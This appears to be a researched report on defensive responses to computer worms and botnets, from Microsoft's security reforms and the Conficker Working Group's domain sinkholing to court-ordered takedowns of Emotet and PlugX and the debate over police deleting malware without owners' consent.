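Microsoft's main evidence was a comparison of Windows 2000, released before the reforms, with Windows Server 2003, the first system to go through most of the new process. Microsoft counted 40 bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 and 9 in the same period for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 78%. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins against 24, a fall of 61%. In an interview, Michael Howard of Microsoft cited 63% fewer serious vulnerabilities in the first year.

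All three comparisons point the same way, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Bulletins are a poor unit of measurement because one bulletin can cover several flaws, and the July 2002 bulletin on SQL Server covered three. Microsoft also decides which flaws get a bulletin and how severe to rate them. It had to rate the Windows 2000 bulletins retroactively because it had no rating system when that product came out. The number of flaws found also depends on how many people are looking. Lipner and Howard called it premature to make conclusive claims, and noted that the samples were small and the periods short.

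The result for the web server, IIS, is more persuasive. In two years Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the version in Windows Server 2003, and it concerned a flaw in a component that was off by default. Code Red had attacked IIS, so many people had a reason to examine it.

However, Windows Server 2003 also had the flaw that Blaster exploited. Thousands of engineers had stopped other work to search its code, yet they missed a critical flaw in a service that was on by default and that strangers could reach over a network. Microsoft had to patch it three months after the product's release. Such a search can make serious flaws rarer, but it can't ensure that the next worm won't find one to exploit.

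The evidence of Service Pack 2's effect comes from Microsoft's tool for removing worms from customers' machines. In late 2005 the tool was still removing between 500 and 800 copies of Blaster a day, 79% of them from the original release of Windows XP and 21% from Service Pack 1, with almost none from Service Pack 2. Microsoft's engineers gave the firewall much of the credit, but Service Pack 2 also contained the patch for the Blaster flaw, so it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed. The figures for Sasser, a similar worm from 2004, showed the same pattern.

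Vulnerable machines never disappeared entirely. Some owners reinstalled Windows from the original disc, which restored the flaw, and the worm soon reinfected their computers. A Microsoft manager told Naraine that such computers would be "eternal carriers".

### Did the reform last?

Microsoft's *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014) acknowledged that security processes designed for boxed products released every three years were not enough for online services that changed constantly and whose attackers included governments.

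The failure that drew the most attention came nine years later. In May 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China began reading email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that let them forge the digital passes people use to get into their accounts. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems made it work for government mailboxes too. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June, in detailed logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft.

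The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in a review published in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic system to warn it that an old key was still in use. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key, and it had left an inaccurate explanation on its website for months. The Board quoted Gates's memo, judged that the company had drifted from it, and urged Microsoft to consider delaying new features until its security had improved.

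The SDL was not designed to catch most of these failures. Its stages are meant to find mistakes in a product before customers receive it, but Microsoft had failed to retire a key and to notice a thief inside a service it ran itself. The move to online services is a weaker explanation for the Board's criticism of Microsoft's priorities, because the 2002 memo had already been about priorities.

Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the review. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security when it conflicted with another goal, almost exactly as Gates had 22 years earlier. The company also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. In April 2025 it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had worked on the initiative full-time for 11 months, and that five of its 28 objectives were nearly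 complete. These figures are the company's own and mostly measure effort. Microsoft had also moved the signing system for consumer accounts onto better protected machines, which directly addresses the 2023 intrusion.

That July, attackers found ways around patches that Microsoft had issued less than two weeks earlier for SharePoint, its document-sharing software, and broke into servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had to issue new patches quickly. Customers who had installed the first patches promptly were still exposed, unlike in 2001, when the problem was that people had not installed the patch.

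### Code, defaults and the update channel

CERT/CC spent years persuading vendors to act, whereas Microsoft changed hundreds of millions of computers within about three years of the memo. It could do this because it controlled the code, the default settings and the update channel. It could order its programmers to look for flaws, turn the firewall on by default, and send the fixes and new settings to machines whose owners had never heard of Blaster. It didn't need agreement from rivals or permission from a court. It also had a strong motive, since the worms were damaging its reputation and customers were beginning to doubt its next products.

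This control worked slowly. Service Pack 2 arrived a year after Blaster, and the 2002 halt took longer to plan than Slammer took to spread around the world. The control could make future worms less likely, but it was of little use against one already spreading. It also did not extend to customers' machines, where an owner could refuse an update or reinstall old software from a disc. The developer of a hosted AI model does not have this last problem.

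When Microsoft's attention moved away from security, no one outside the company could use these controls either. The Review Board could recommend that Microsoft put security ahead of new features, but could not require it.

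## How did the Conficker Working Group cut a worm off from its author?

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a Windows patch outside its monthly schedule because attackers already had working code for the flaw and a worm could exploit it. Conficker, a worm that did so, appeared on 21 November. A second variant appeared on 29 December and also spread by guessing weak passwords and through USB sticks. In January 2009, the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Conficker soon infected millions of machines, including some in the British, French and German armed forces.

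Slammer's copies only spread, but Conficker's also contacted its author's servers every few hours to check for new software, which made the infected machines a botnet. Nobody could force the machines' owners to install the patch, so a group of companies and researchers tried to block this contact instead.

### A new list of names every day

Until then, most botnets had looked for their operators at no more than a few dozen fixed domain names, and defenders had become good at blocking those. Conficker's copies tried new names every day. *A Foray into Conficker’s Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, analyzes the first two variants and explains how this worked.

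Each copy of the worm gets the date from a large website, such as Google or Yahoo, so it doesn't matter if the infected machine's own clock is wrong. The copy uses the date as the starting point for a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting point. It turns this sequence into 250 domain names, each with five to eleven letters and an ending such as .com or .info. All copies of a variant therefore produce the same 250 names on the same day, and a different 250 the next day, without exchanging any messages. They look up the names and request a file from any server they find.

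The author could do the same calculation, register one name from a future day's list and wait for the infected machines to connect. To stop this, defenders had to take all 250 names on each day's list. The first two variants, A and B, used different constants in the calculation and produced different lists, so the defenders needed 500 names a day.

Every copy of the worm contained the calculation that produced its lists of domain names, so once researchers had extracted it, they could work out the lists months ahead. But they could not take over the botnet, because the copies ran a file only if it carried a digital signature made with a secret key. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) concluded that forging this signature was practically impossible. A defender who registered one of the domains could see infected machines connect to it but could not order them to delete the worm.

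### How a sinkhole works

The security company FireEye had tried the same defence in November 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye registered the domain names before the criminals could, and kept them out for about two weeks. Then it could no longer afford the registration fees, and the criminals regained control of the botnet.

Sinkholing begins with researchers running the worm's calculation for future dates to predict the names it will use. They then check whether anyone already owns those names, because short random names sometimes match real ones. Conficker's list for 13 March 2009 included a name owned by Southwest Airlines, whose website might have slowed down or failed under visits from infected machines. The airline redirected that name to the defenders in time.

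The defenders then register the free names, or ask the registry to block them so that nobody can. Either measure keeps the author out, but a blocked name doesn't connect to any server, so the defenders learn nothing from it. They can point a registered name at a sinkhole, a server that records the time of each visit and the visitor's numerical internet address. Conficker's copies also reported how many other machines they had infected.

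Counting the infected machines is difficult. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found 223 million different addresses in the sinkhole's records for 2009, although the botnet had only several million machines. Many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so one machine can appear many times. A company's machines may also share one address and be counted as one. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses hour by hour.

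The last step is to tell the owners of the infected machines. The sinkhole's operator can see which provider an address belongs to, but usually only the provider knows which customer was using it at the time. The records therefore have to reach the provider, which must contact the customer, who must clean the machine. National response teams now often pass such records on. In its *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, for example, NCSC Ireland asks recipients to disconnect and investigate each listed machine.

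### From one small firm to ICANN

In January 2009 a small company called Support Intelligence was registering all 500 domain names a day, or about 15,000 a month. It was paying for them itself, though Microsoft and a few other companies contributed money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's account of the response, describes the arrangement as an unreasonable burden on a single individual. On 28 January, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the fees.

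The registries kept the master records, so they could take the names for much less money than a customer could. Only three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, ran the five domain endings that variant A used. On 3 February their staff met ICANN's managers and lawyers, the FBI, Microsoft and several researchers at a conference in Atlanta on the security of the domain name system. The registries volunteered to block the names. ICANN waived its fees, which it had never been asked to do for such a reason, and dealt with the contract terms that might have prevented the blocking.

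Variant B also used three national domain endings, including China's .cn. The Chinese registry agreed quickly once a public holiday was over, although the group had expected China to be difficult. The registry ran its own sinkhole, and sharing its data with the Americans later caused arguments.

On 12 February, Microsoft announced the partnership, which became known as the Conficker Working Group. It also offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's author. That day the group held every domain name on Conficker's lists for the next ten days. A member recalled in SecurityWeek that lists of 250 names had been almost manageable by hand.

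### Fifty thousand names a day

Four days after the announcement, the worm's author responded with a modified version of B that could receive updates without looking up a domain name. Variant C followed at the end of February. Its copies were set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 endings, most of them national. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), which calls this variant D, says that blocking them all seemed impossible at first.

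| Variant | Names in use from | Names a day | Endings | What each machine tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | the whole list, every three hours |
| B | 1 January 2009 | 250 | 8 | the whole list, every two hours |
| C | 1 April 2009 | 50,000 | about 110 | 500 names, once a day |

Variant C reached machines mainly as an update to B, so the group's first task was to keep the author from registering B's domain names. Some machines still picked up C on 5 March, and more did so on 10 and 17 March through domain names that the group had mistakenly left unregistered. *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned* (2011), which the consultancy The Rendon Group wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, is the fullest account of the group. It gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another, and estimates that nearly a million computers moved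 to C.

Meanwhile, ICANN had about three weeks to reach more than 100 national registries. It had never tried to coordinate an emergency with all of them, and some of its contact details were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. Each registry received a briefing and its own list of names to block. Some wanted to check their national laws, others would not block names without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Piscitello points out that even a day's delay matters when the list changes daily. A court could in principle have approved months of names at once, since the group could predict them, but there was little time to explain this to judges in several countries.

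Most registries cooperated, and on 1 April nothing happened. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders had blocked every name, but also that a few registries believed the request would break their national rules. The two statements are a little hard to reconcile, although those registries may have found another way to comply.

### What does one missed name cost?

With variants A and B, missing a single domain name could let the author regain control of the botnet. Every infected machine tried every name on the list, so within two or three hours the author could in theory reach almost every machine that was switched on. But the author's server might have failed first. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) notes that visits from more than three million machines could overwhelm it.

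With variant C, each machine picked its own 500 domain names from the day's 50,000. If the group missed one name, about 1% of the machines would try it that day.

If the defenders missed one name every day, the author would reach 1% of the machines each day, including some he had already reached. Each machine would have a 99% chance of not being reached on a given day and about a 74% chance (0.99^30) of not being reached for 30 days in a row, so he would reach about 26% of the machines within a month. Symantec estimated a third, which is a little high. These figures assume that every machine is online every day and is equally likely to choose any name.

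So a single clerical error did less damage with C than with A and B, but a registry that refused to help was much more dangerous. If the 50,000 names were spread evenly over 110 endings, each registry would have about 455 of them, and a machine that tried 500 names would try an average of four or five from each registry. An author who registered all 455 names at one uncooperative registry would reach about 99% of the machines in a day. Registering that many names would cost money and attract attention, but the defence still depended on the cooperation of nearly every registry in the world.

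Variant C's machines could also pass files directly to one another, without a domain name or server, so if 1% of them collected an update, they could give it to the rest. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy meant to exhaust them. In April the author sent out an update through this peer-to-peer network, which the group's work on domain names could not prevent. Sinkholes can work against peer-to-peer botnets, but defenders have to insert their own machines into the network. Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage* lists such an operation, which the US Justice Department announced in September 2026, against a botnet called Sality.

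### Who belonged to the group, and what gave it the right to act?

The group listed 30 organisations as members, including Microsoft, competing antivirus companies, the registries, ICANN, universities, and Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. Microsoft's T.J. Campana led them at first and Rodney Joffe of Neustar later, but neither could give orders. One member told the Rendon Group that anyone forced to do something "they didn't want to do" would have quit.

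People joined the group when a member knew them and could vouch for them. Most of the early members had worked together before, so they could share sensitive data within days and without contracts. But this way of recruiting also left out useful people. One researcher joined more than a month late because, he said, nobody had invited him and his colleagues. As the national registries joined, the mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. In mid-March the group split into smaller teams for jobs such as analysing the worm, registering names and running the sinkholes.

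Rivals also had reasons to distrust one another. A list of infected machines is valuable to a company that sells clean-up services and to criminals looking for machines to break into. The group therefore moved its sinkhole data to Georgia Tech, which the members considered neutral, and agreed on rules for access. It also asked researchers to hold back some findings. Leder and Werner cut a section on weaknesses in Conficker from the public version of their paper at the group's request.

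The working group relied on the control that registries already had over their own records and on ICANN's willingness to relax its contracts, not on powers granted by a law or court order. For most names this was enough, because blocking a name that nobody owns takes nothing away from anyone. If a name already had an owner and the group could not confirm that the site was legitimate, the registrar or registry would take it down. The Rendon Group found that this removed few legitimate sites and reports that their owners got them back promptly, but it concedes that some people might question the working group's authority to act without oversight.

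Piscitello quotes an unnamed security expert who warned that the first group to break the rules gets some leeway and the second gets less. ICANN later created a formal procedure for registries of general endings such as .com to request a waiver during an emergency. This removes one obstacle for the next group, but the procedure does not bind national registries, whose agreement had been the hardest to obtain.

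### Unpaid work and the government

The group had no budget, and many members worked on it at night and on weekends around other full-time jobs. Registries blocked domain names at their own expense, and Georgia Tech took storage space from other security projects. In *Conficker*, a report by InternetNews.com, a director at Afilias said her company alone had blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within the year.

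Members blamed the missed domain names in March mainly on human error. Some thought two or three paid staff could have prevented some of the misses by checking the lists, but others thought mistakes would have happened anyway. Many members were exhausted by the end, and one suggested that Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords, had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker.

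The US government contributed little directly, though it funded the research institute SRI, whose analysts reverse-engineered the worm. Members of the group had informal contacts at several agencies, but US-CERT, the government's own response team, did not join the mailing list until mid-March. Members complained that they gave the government information and got almost none back. Some found their research copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. This was dangerous because officials who saw the same finding in two places might think two teams had confirmed it. In May 2009, President Obama called the response to Conficker disorganised, which members took as a criticism of the federal government.

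The volunteers were trying to prevent a public emergency, such as an attack on hospitals or power companies using millions of machines, but they could have stopped whenever they got tired or their employers objected. Piscitello warns that people this capable may not be available at short notice, or for two emergencies at once. Some members of the group thought that fighting worms was plainly the US government's job, while others feared that American leadership would make it harder to get help from other countries. China's cooperation suggests that this fear was reasonable.

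The 15 members whom the Rendon Group interviewed preferred new groups for new threats, with shared tools and no more than five paid staff. None wanted a permanent organisation to manage every threat. Piscitello also thought that formal structures should support volunteers rather than replace them, and described ICANN's proposal for a standing response team for the domain name system. A small staff would have cost very little compared with the work members were already donating.

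### Contained, but not cleaned

All but one of the members interviewed considered the group at least a qualified success because it had kept the worm's author from using the botnet for a major attack. They had an incentive to judge their own work favorably, and they reviewed the report before publication. But the sinkhole records support part of their verdict. Millions of machines infected with variants A and B kept contacting domains that the defenders controlled, and there is no sign that the author reached those machines through domain names again after the mistakes in March.

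The claim is weaker for variant C. In April the author sent an update through the peer-to-peer network that installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the fake product, at $50 to $100 each. In 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind it. So the author did use part of the botnet, apparently by renting it to other criminals.

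Nobody knows what the author would have done with the rest, either. The Rendon Group observes that he does not seem to have tried his hardest, and the publicity may have frightened him off. A determined author could have kept looking for gaps in the lists. The working group made the botnet much harder to use, but the lack of a major attack does not prove that it prevented one.

The members were much harsher about clean-up, which one of them called an "absolute failure". The group had not made clean-up a goal at the start and had no authority over the infected machines. The worm also hindered clean-up by disabling Windows updates and blocking antivirus websites. More than seven million systems were still infected in late October 2009, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*. A Shadowserver member called the botnet "a giant engine idling" in Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown*.

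Several countries set up national centres to help internet providers notify their customers and help the customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries using sinkhole records from 2009 to 2014, and found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. A country's level of technical development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference between countries. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of old Windows XP machines, so many infections may have ended only when the owner replaced the computer.

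The study suggests that a website and a call centre are not enough to reach people who have ignored a worm for years, but it does not show that the national centres are useless. Germany's opened in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's work on Conficker had come earlier. Finland, which the study did not count among the countries with a centre, had kept infection rates low for years by having its national response team, telecoms regulator and main providers work together.

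Asghari and colleagues also suspect that some providers did not notify customers because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, successful containment made clean-up less likely. The machines were still unsafe because they had gone years without updates. Nearly a million remained infected after six years, and The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the infected machines also carried GameOver Zeus, a botnet still active long after Conficker's author had gone quiet.

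The sinkholes therefore had to keep running. Ziegast, who helped maintain them, reported in his talk *Does the DGA work?* (2021) that the domain names generated by variants A and B still attracted about 500 visits a second. Only two of the 110 registries were still taking part for variant C, which he considered impossible to contain. The group's prepared lists of names had run out at the end of 2020, because nobody had expected to need them for so long. Before asking the registries for another year, Ziegast asked the people who used the data whether it was still worth the trouble, and one organisation replied that, sadly, it was.

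## What do court orders and police takedowns add, and how long do they hold?

The Conficker Working Group depended on the registries' consent and could not have forced a hosting company to switch off a server. A takedown, the coordinated seizure or disabling of a botnet's servers and domains, relies on a court's power to compel compliance. Since 2010, companies and police have used court orders first to take servers away from botnet operators, then to send commands to infected machines, and eventually to delete files from those machines without asking the owners.

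### Seizing domains and servers

In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet that sent spam from hundreds of thousands of computers, by the company's estimate. After months of preparation, it asked a federal court in Virginia for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue quickly to prevent harm while a case is pending. The judge heard the request in secret because the operators would have moved if they had known about it. The order cut off 277 domain names, and Microsoft's technicians disrupted the channel Waledac's machines used to pass commands to one another.

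Rustock, a larger spam botnet of about a million machines, found its servers by numerical address, so Microsoft needed to seize the servers themselves. Some of Rustock's spam misused Microsoft's name, so the company used trademark law, which lets a court order the seizure of equipment used for counterfeiting. In March 2011, again after months of work, federal marshals and Microsoft staff entered hosting companies in seven American cities and removed the servers. The spam stopped almost at once. By July, Microsoft estimated that the botnet was less than half its former size.

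A company can bring a civil suit of this kind without identifying the criminals or waiting for the police. But the order binds only people within the court's jurisdiction, and it does not remove the malware from infected computers.

### A server that says stop

Coreflood recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords, and kept collecting even when its servers did not respond, so seizing the servers alone would not have been enough. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* describes the prosecutors' response in April 2011. They filed a civil complaint in Connecticut against 13 unnamed defendants for fraud and illegal interception, and used criminal warrants to seize five servers and 29 domain names. They also obtained a restraining order that let the government run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United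 States contacted a substitute server, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

By then, Coreflood had existed for nearly a decade and infected more than two million computers, hundreds of thousands of which were still active. Microsoft gave the agencies technical advice based on Waledac and Rustock.

The command stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted. Coreflood then ran again, contacted the server and received the same command, so the government had to keep the server running and needed the court's continued permission to do so. The government asked for an injunction eleven days after the seizures. The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reported that signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad. The court granted the injunction, according to the US Department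 of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

The foreign figure is more revealing because computers abroad never received the command to stop, so most of the decline must have had another cause. Prosecutors said that Coreflood had stayed ahead of antivirus programs by updating itself often, and that these programs caught up once the updates ended. If so, the seizure did more for clean-up than the command did. The percentages are rough, though, because they are based on signals, which depend on how often people restart their computers, and because the last day counted was Good Friday, when many offices were closed.

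The command still helped contain the damage. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could focus on repairs because the program was no longer sending out data.

The government offered to uninstall Coreflood only for owners it could identify who gave written consent. It also promised to tell owners how to opt out of the stop command if they wanted to keep Coreflood running.

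### Breaking up a peer-to-peer network

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords and spread ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment), had no central server that police could replace. Each infected machine kept a list of others and exchanged orders and updates with them. If this exchange failed, the machines fell back on a changing list of domain names, much as machines infected with Conficker did.

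Defenders had to cut both channels at once, since the operators could use either to repair the other. The FBI, police in more than ten countries and security researchers cut both in June 2014, after months of planning. The researchers fed the machines false entries for their lists until the lists contained only servers that the defenders ran, while registries redirected the fallback names. A federal court in Pittsburgh had authorised the redirection in a civil case, and prosecutors separately charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian whom they accused of leading the operators. The US Department of Justice later cited the case, along with those of the Coreflood and Dridex botnets, as a precedent for substitute servers.

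The FBI estimated that GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. In July the Justice Department reported that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active ones, but that the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. Bogachev was never arrested.

### Police send the update

Emotet spread through email attachments and then installed other criminals' programs, including ransomware. In 2017 it disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, according to an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021).

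Each copy of Emotet carried the numerical addresses of dozens of web servers, so there were no domain names to seize. The operators had hacked most of these servers without the owners' knowledge. About every fifteen minutes, each copy tried to contact the servers in turn, and they relayed its messages to other servers that the operators rented.

The Emotet investigation took two years and involved eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). In the talk *Gefangen im Netz*, Bertram (2022), one of the German prosecutors, traces its beginning to a server in Brazil whose logs anyone could read. The logs led to a machine in Germany. That machine was a dead end, but police analysis of the malware produced better leads. On 26 January 2021 the police took over the operators' servers. Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and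 police cooperation, coordinated the operation, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

Police then replaced a file on one of the servers with their own, and Emotet's copies downloaded it as a routine update. The new file contained different encryption keys and a list of servers that police controlled. The operators could no longer reach any machine that had installed the update.

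SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the file also had a timer, which began uninstalling Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock. According to Bertram's more exact account, the file stopped Emotet's processes, kept it from restarting, and left the criminals' program quarantined on the machine. It did nothing about ransomware or password stealers that Emotet had already installed. Over the previous three months, response teams had given internet providers the addresses of infected machines so that owners could look for these other programs.

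The legal basis differed by country. German prosecutors obtained what Bertram calls a "hybrid" order, which combined rules on seizure with rules on technical surveillance and covered systems that investigators had not yet discovered. Dutch police could use a new law that allows them to hack. The FBI had not placed the file on the server, but it obtained American warrants in case a court decided that it had acted jointly with the foreign police.

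The best guide to how many machines the police reached is Bertram's figure of more than 50,000 redirected systems. SecurityWeek put the number at about a million. Newman gives 1.6 million addresses worldwide, but this covers every machine that seemed to be infected at some time between April 2020 and January 2021, and many had probably been cleaned or had changed address by the end. In the United States, more than 45,000 computers appeared to be infected, and about 2,000 had received the police file after three and a half weeks. A computer could receive the file only if it was switched on and contacted the right server.

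### A warrant to delete

PlugX is spying software that spreads on USB sticks. US authorities attribute this version to hackers paid by the Chinese government. Its copies checked a single IP address for commands, and French police had gained access to the server there. Sekoia, a French security company, had found that the software had a built-in command to delete itself.

The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains how the FBI used this command. The server requested each infected computer's address and, if the computer was in the United States, sent PlugX the command to delete itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect anything else on the machine.

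Its authority was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally approve searches only in the judge's own district, but this rule lets one judge approve remote searches anywhere in the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying data, but does not mention deletion. In its affidavit, the FBI treats deleting the malware as a way of seizing it.

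Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI needed nine of them between August 2024 and 3 January 2025 because it could act on an infected computer only when that computer contacted the server. The preparation took longer, as the FBI's count of American IP addresses contacting the server begins in September 2023, almost a year before the first warrant.

The operation cleaned a total of about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* adds that Sekoia's method was used in ten other countries, with 59,475 delete commands sent to 5,539 addresses. The FBI had seen at least 45,000 American addresses, but the number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of machines, as the Conficker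 records showed. PlugX can also return from an infected USB stick.

The FBI had used the same rule before. In April 2021 it asked a court in Texas for permission to remove web shells, which are hidden back doors, from privately owned Microsoft Exchange mail servers (US Department of Justice, 2021). The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* reports a January 2024 operation on hundreds of home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had been using.

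### One lucky domain and one helpful worm

Every operation described so far took months or years to prepare, but on 12 May 2017 one person stopped the WannaCry worm in an afternoon. The worm encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England.

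Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found an unregistered domain name in WannaCry's code and bought it for about $11. He routinely registered such names to run sinkholes. Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact this name before doing anything else and quit if it got an answer, so new copies stopped spreading once the name worked. Hutchins learned only afterwards that his registration had stopped them.

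Registering the domain needed no court order because nobody owned it. It worked only because WannaCry's author had left a switch in the program, for reasons that are still unclear, and had not registered the domain. Hutchins could not be sure in advance that a response from the domain would not make things worse. The switch did nothing for files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it failed on networks where the worm could not reach the Internet directly. Within days, versions appeared that checked a different domain or had no check at all. Other attackers tried to knock the domain offline, which would have reactivated the original worm.

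Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, was written to protect machines against Blaster by patching them. Before entering a machine, it sent a short message to check that the machine was there. Messages from thousands of copies clogged networks that Blaster had left working, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and delayed Air Canada's check-in. Welchia had no off switch, and although its author had set it to remove itself in 2004, that was too late to prevent the disruption in August.

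Unlike Welchia, the police commands against Emotet and PlugX did not copy themselves and went only to machines that were already infected and had asked for instructions. The FBI also tested the PlugX command first. An untested command sent to the same machines could still have done a lot of damage.

### Should the state change private machines without consent?

In 2011 the US government wanted owners' written consent before it uninstalled the Coreflood malware from their computers. By 2024 it was deleting PlugX first and telling owners afterwards through their internet providers. The government argued in its affidavit that early notice would create publicity, and that the hackers could then alter the malware on the remaining machines.

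The case for acting without consent is that most owners do not know about the infection, that finding thousands of them takes longer than the malware needs to do harm, and that an infected machine also endangers other people. Conficker supports this argument, since notices and help centres had little visible effect. But an owner who hears about a deletion only afterwards cannot object, keep evidence, or warn the police that the machine runs something delicate. In Germany, critics argued that the federal police had exceeded their powers in acting against Emotet, even though the result was welcome.

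Germany has since written such powers into law. The Bundesregierung's June 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), lets two federal police forces forbid the operation of a dangerous system, redirect its traffic, and read, delete or alter data connected with an attack, if necessary without the owner's knowledge. Anyone who refuses an order to shut a system down can be fined up to €500,000. Police must undo their changes afterwards where technically possible. The bill also budgets for permanent staff, including 264 posts at the Federal Criminal Police. The Bundestag approved the new powers in November, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026), and the upper house also approved them, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026).

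The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German society of computer scientists, had asked the government to drop these police powers from an earlier draft. It argued that police who want to enter other people's systems will need a stock of unpatched flaws, which gives them a reason to keep those flaws secret. It also warned that attackers usually work through the hacked machines of third parties, so police may interfere with a hospital or a power company. The draft required a court order only for private individuals' systems and had no special rule on who pays if the police break something.

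These objections apply less to the operations against Coreflood, Emotet and PlugX, which used the malware's own channel. They needed no secret flaws, and each connection identified an infected machine. Both risks are much greater if police break into a server because an attack seems to come from it. The society also wrote that German police had never actively intervened in other people's systems, which overlooks the Emotet uninstaller.

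Its complaint about courts is harder to answer. The June bill still required a judge's order only where police could collect data from a private person's system, with a three-day grace period in an emergency. It therefore gave a family laptop more protection than a hospital's control system, where a mistake could hurt far more people. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, acknowledged that the government had narrowed the bill, for example by limiting deletion to attack-related data, but maintained its criticism.

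An American judge has to approve each warrant under Rule 41. But nobody represents the owners, and the judge relies on the FBI's word that the command is harmless. The FBI seems to have been right so far.

### How long do takedowns hold?

Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the police took it over. Its operators had built a new botnet rather than recovering the old machines. They paid or persuaded another criminal group to install Emotet on computers already infected with that group's program, TrickBot. Police had searched the homes of a suspect and two witnesses in Ukraine, but enough of the people behind Emotet remained free to rebuild it, and they still had the code.

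Other malware has returned in much the same way:

| Malware | Takedown | First reported return |
|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | June 2014 | July 2014, as a new variant |
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | December 2023 |
| Bumblebee | May 2024 | October 2024 |
| Lumma | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | November 2025 |

The table includes only malware that came back, so it can't show how often takedowns fail. It leaves out Rustock, for example, which never recovered. Malware can also return on a small scale. The new GameOver Zeus had to start again without the machines the old one had infected.

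Lumma, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals, had the fastest full recovery. Microsoft had counted 394,000 infected Windows computers in two months, and in May 2025 it used a civil order from a court in Georgia to take about 2,300 domain names. The Justice Department seized two domains where customers logged in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those a day later. But the security company Trend Micro found that attacks had returned to roughly their usual level by July. They fell again that autumn after someone, probably a rival, published personal details of people said to run Lumma, and customers began moving to competing products.

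European police have responded to such recoveries by repeating their takedowns. Operation Endgame, which Europol supports, began in May 2024 with four arrests and action against more than 100 servers and 2,000 domain names. A second round a year later took down about 300 servers and led to 20 arrest warrants. It had to target Bumblebee again, along with Qakbot. In November 2025 a third round disabled more than 1,000 servers, most of them connected with Rhadamanthys, another password stealer. These totals measure police activity and are weak evidence of how much crime followed.

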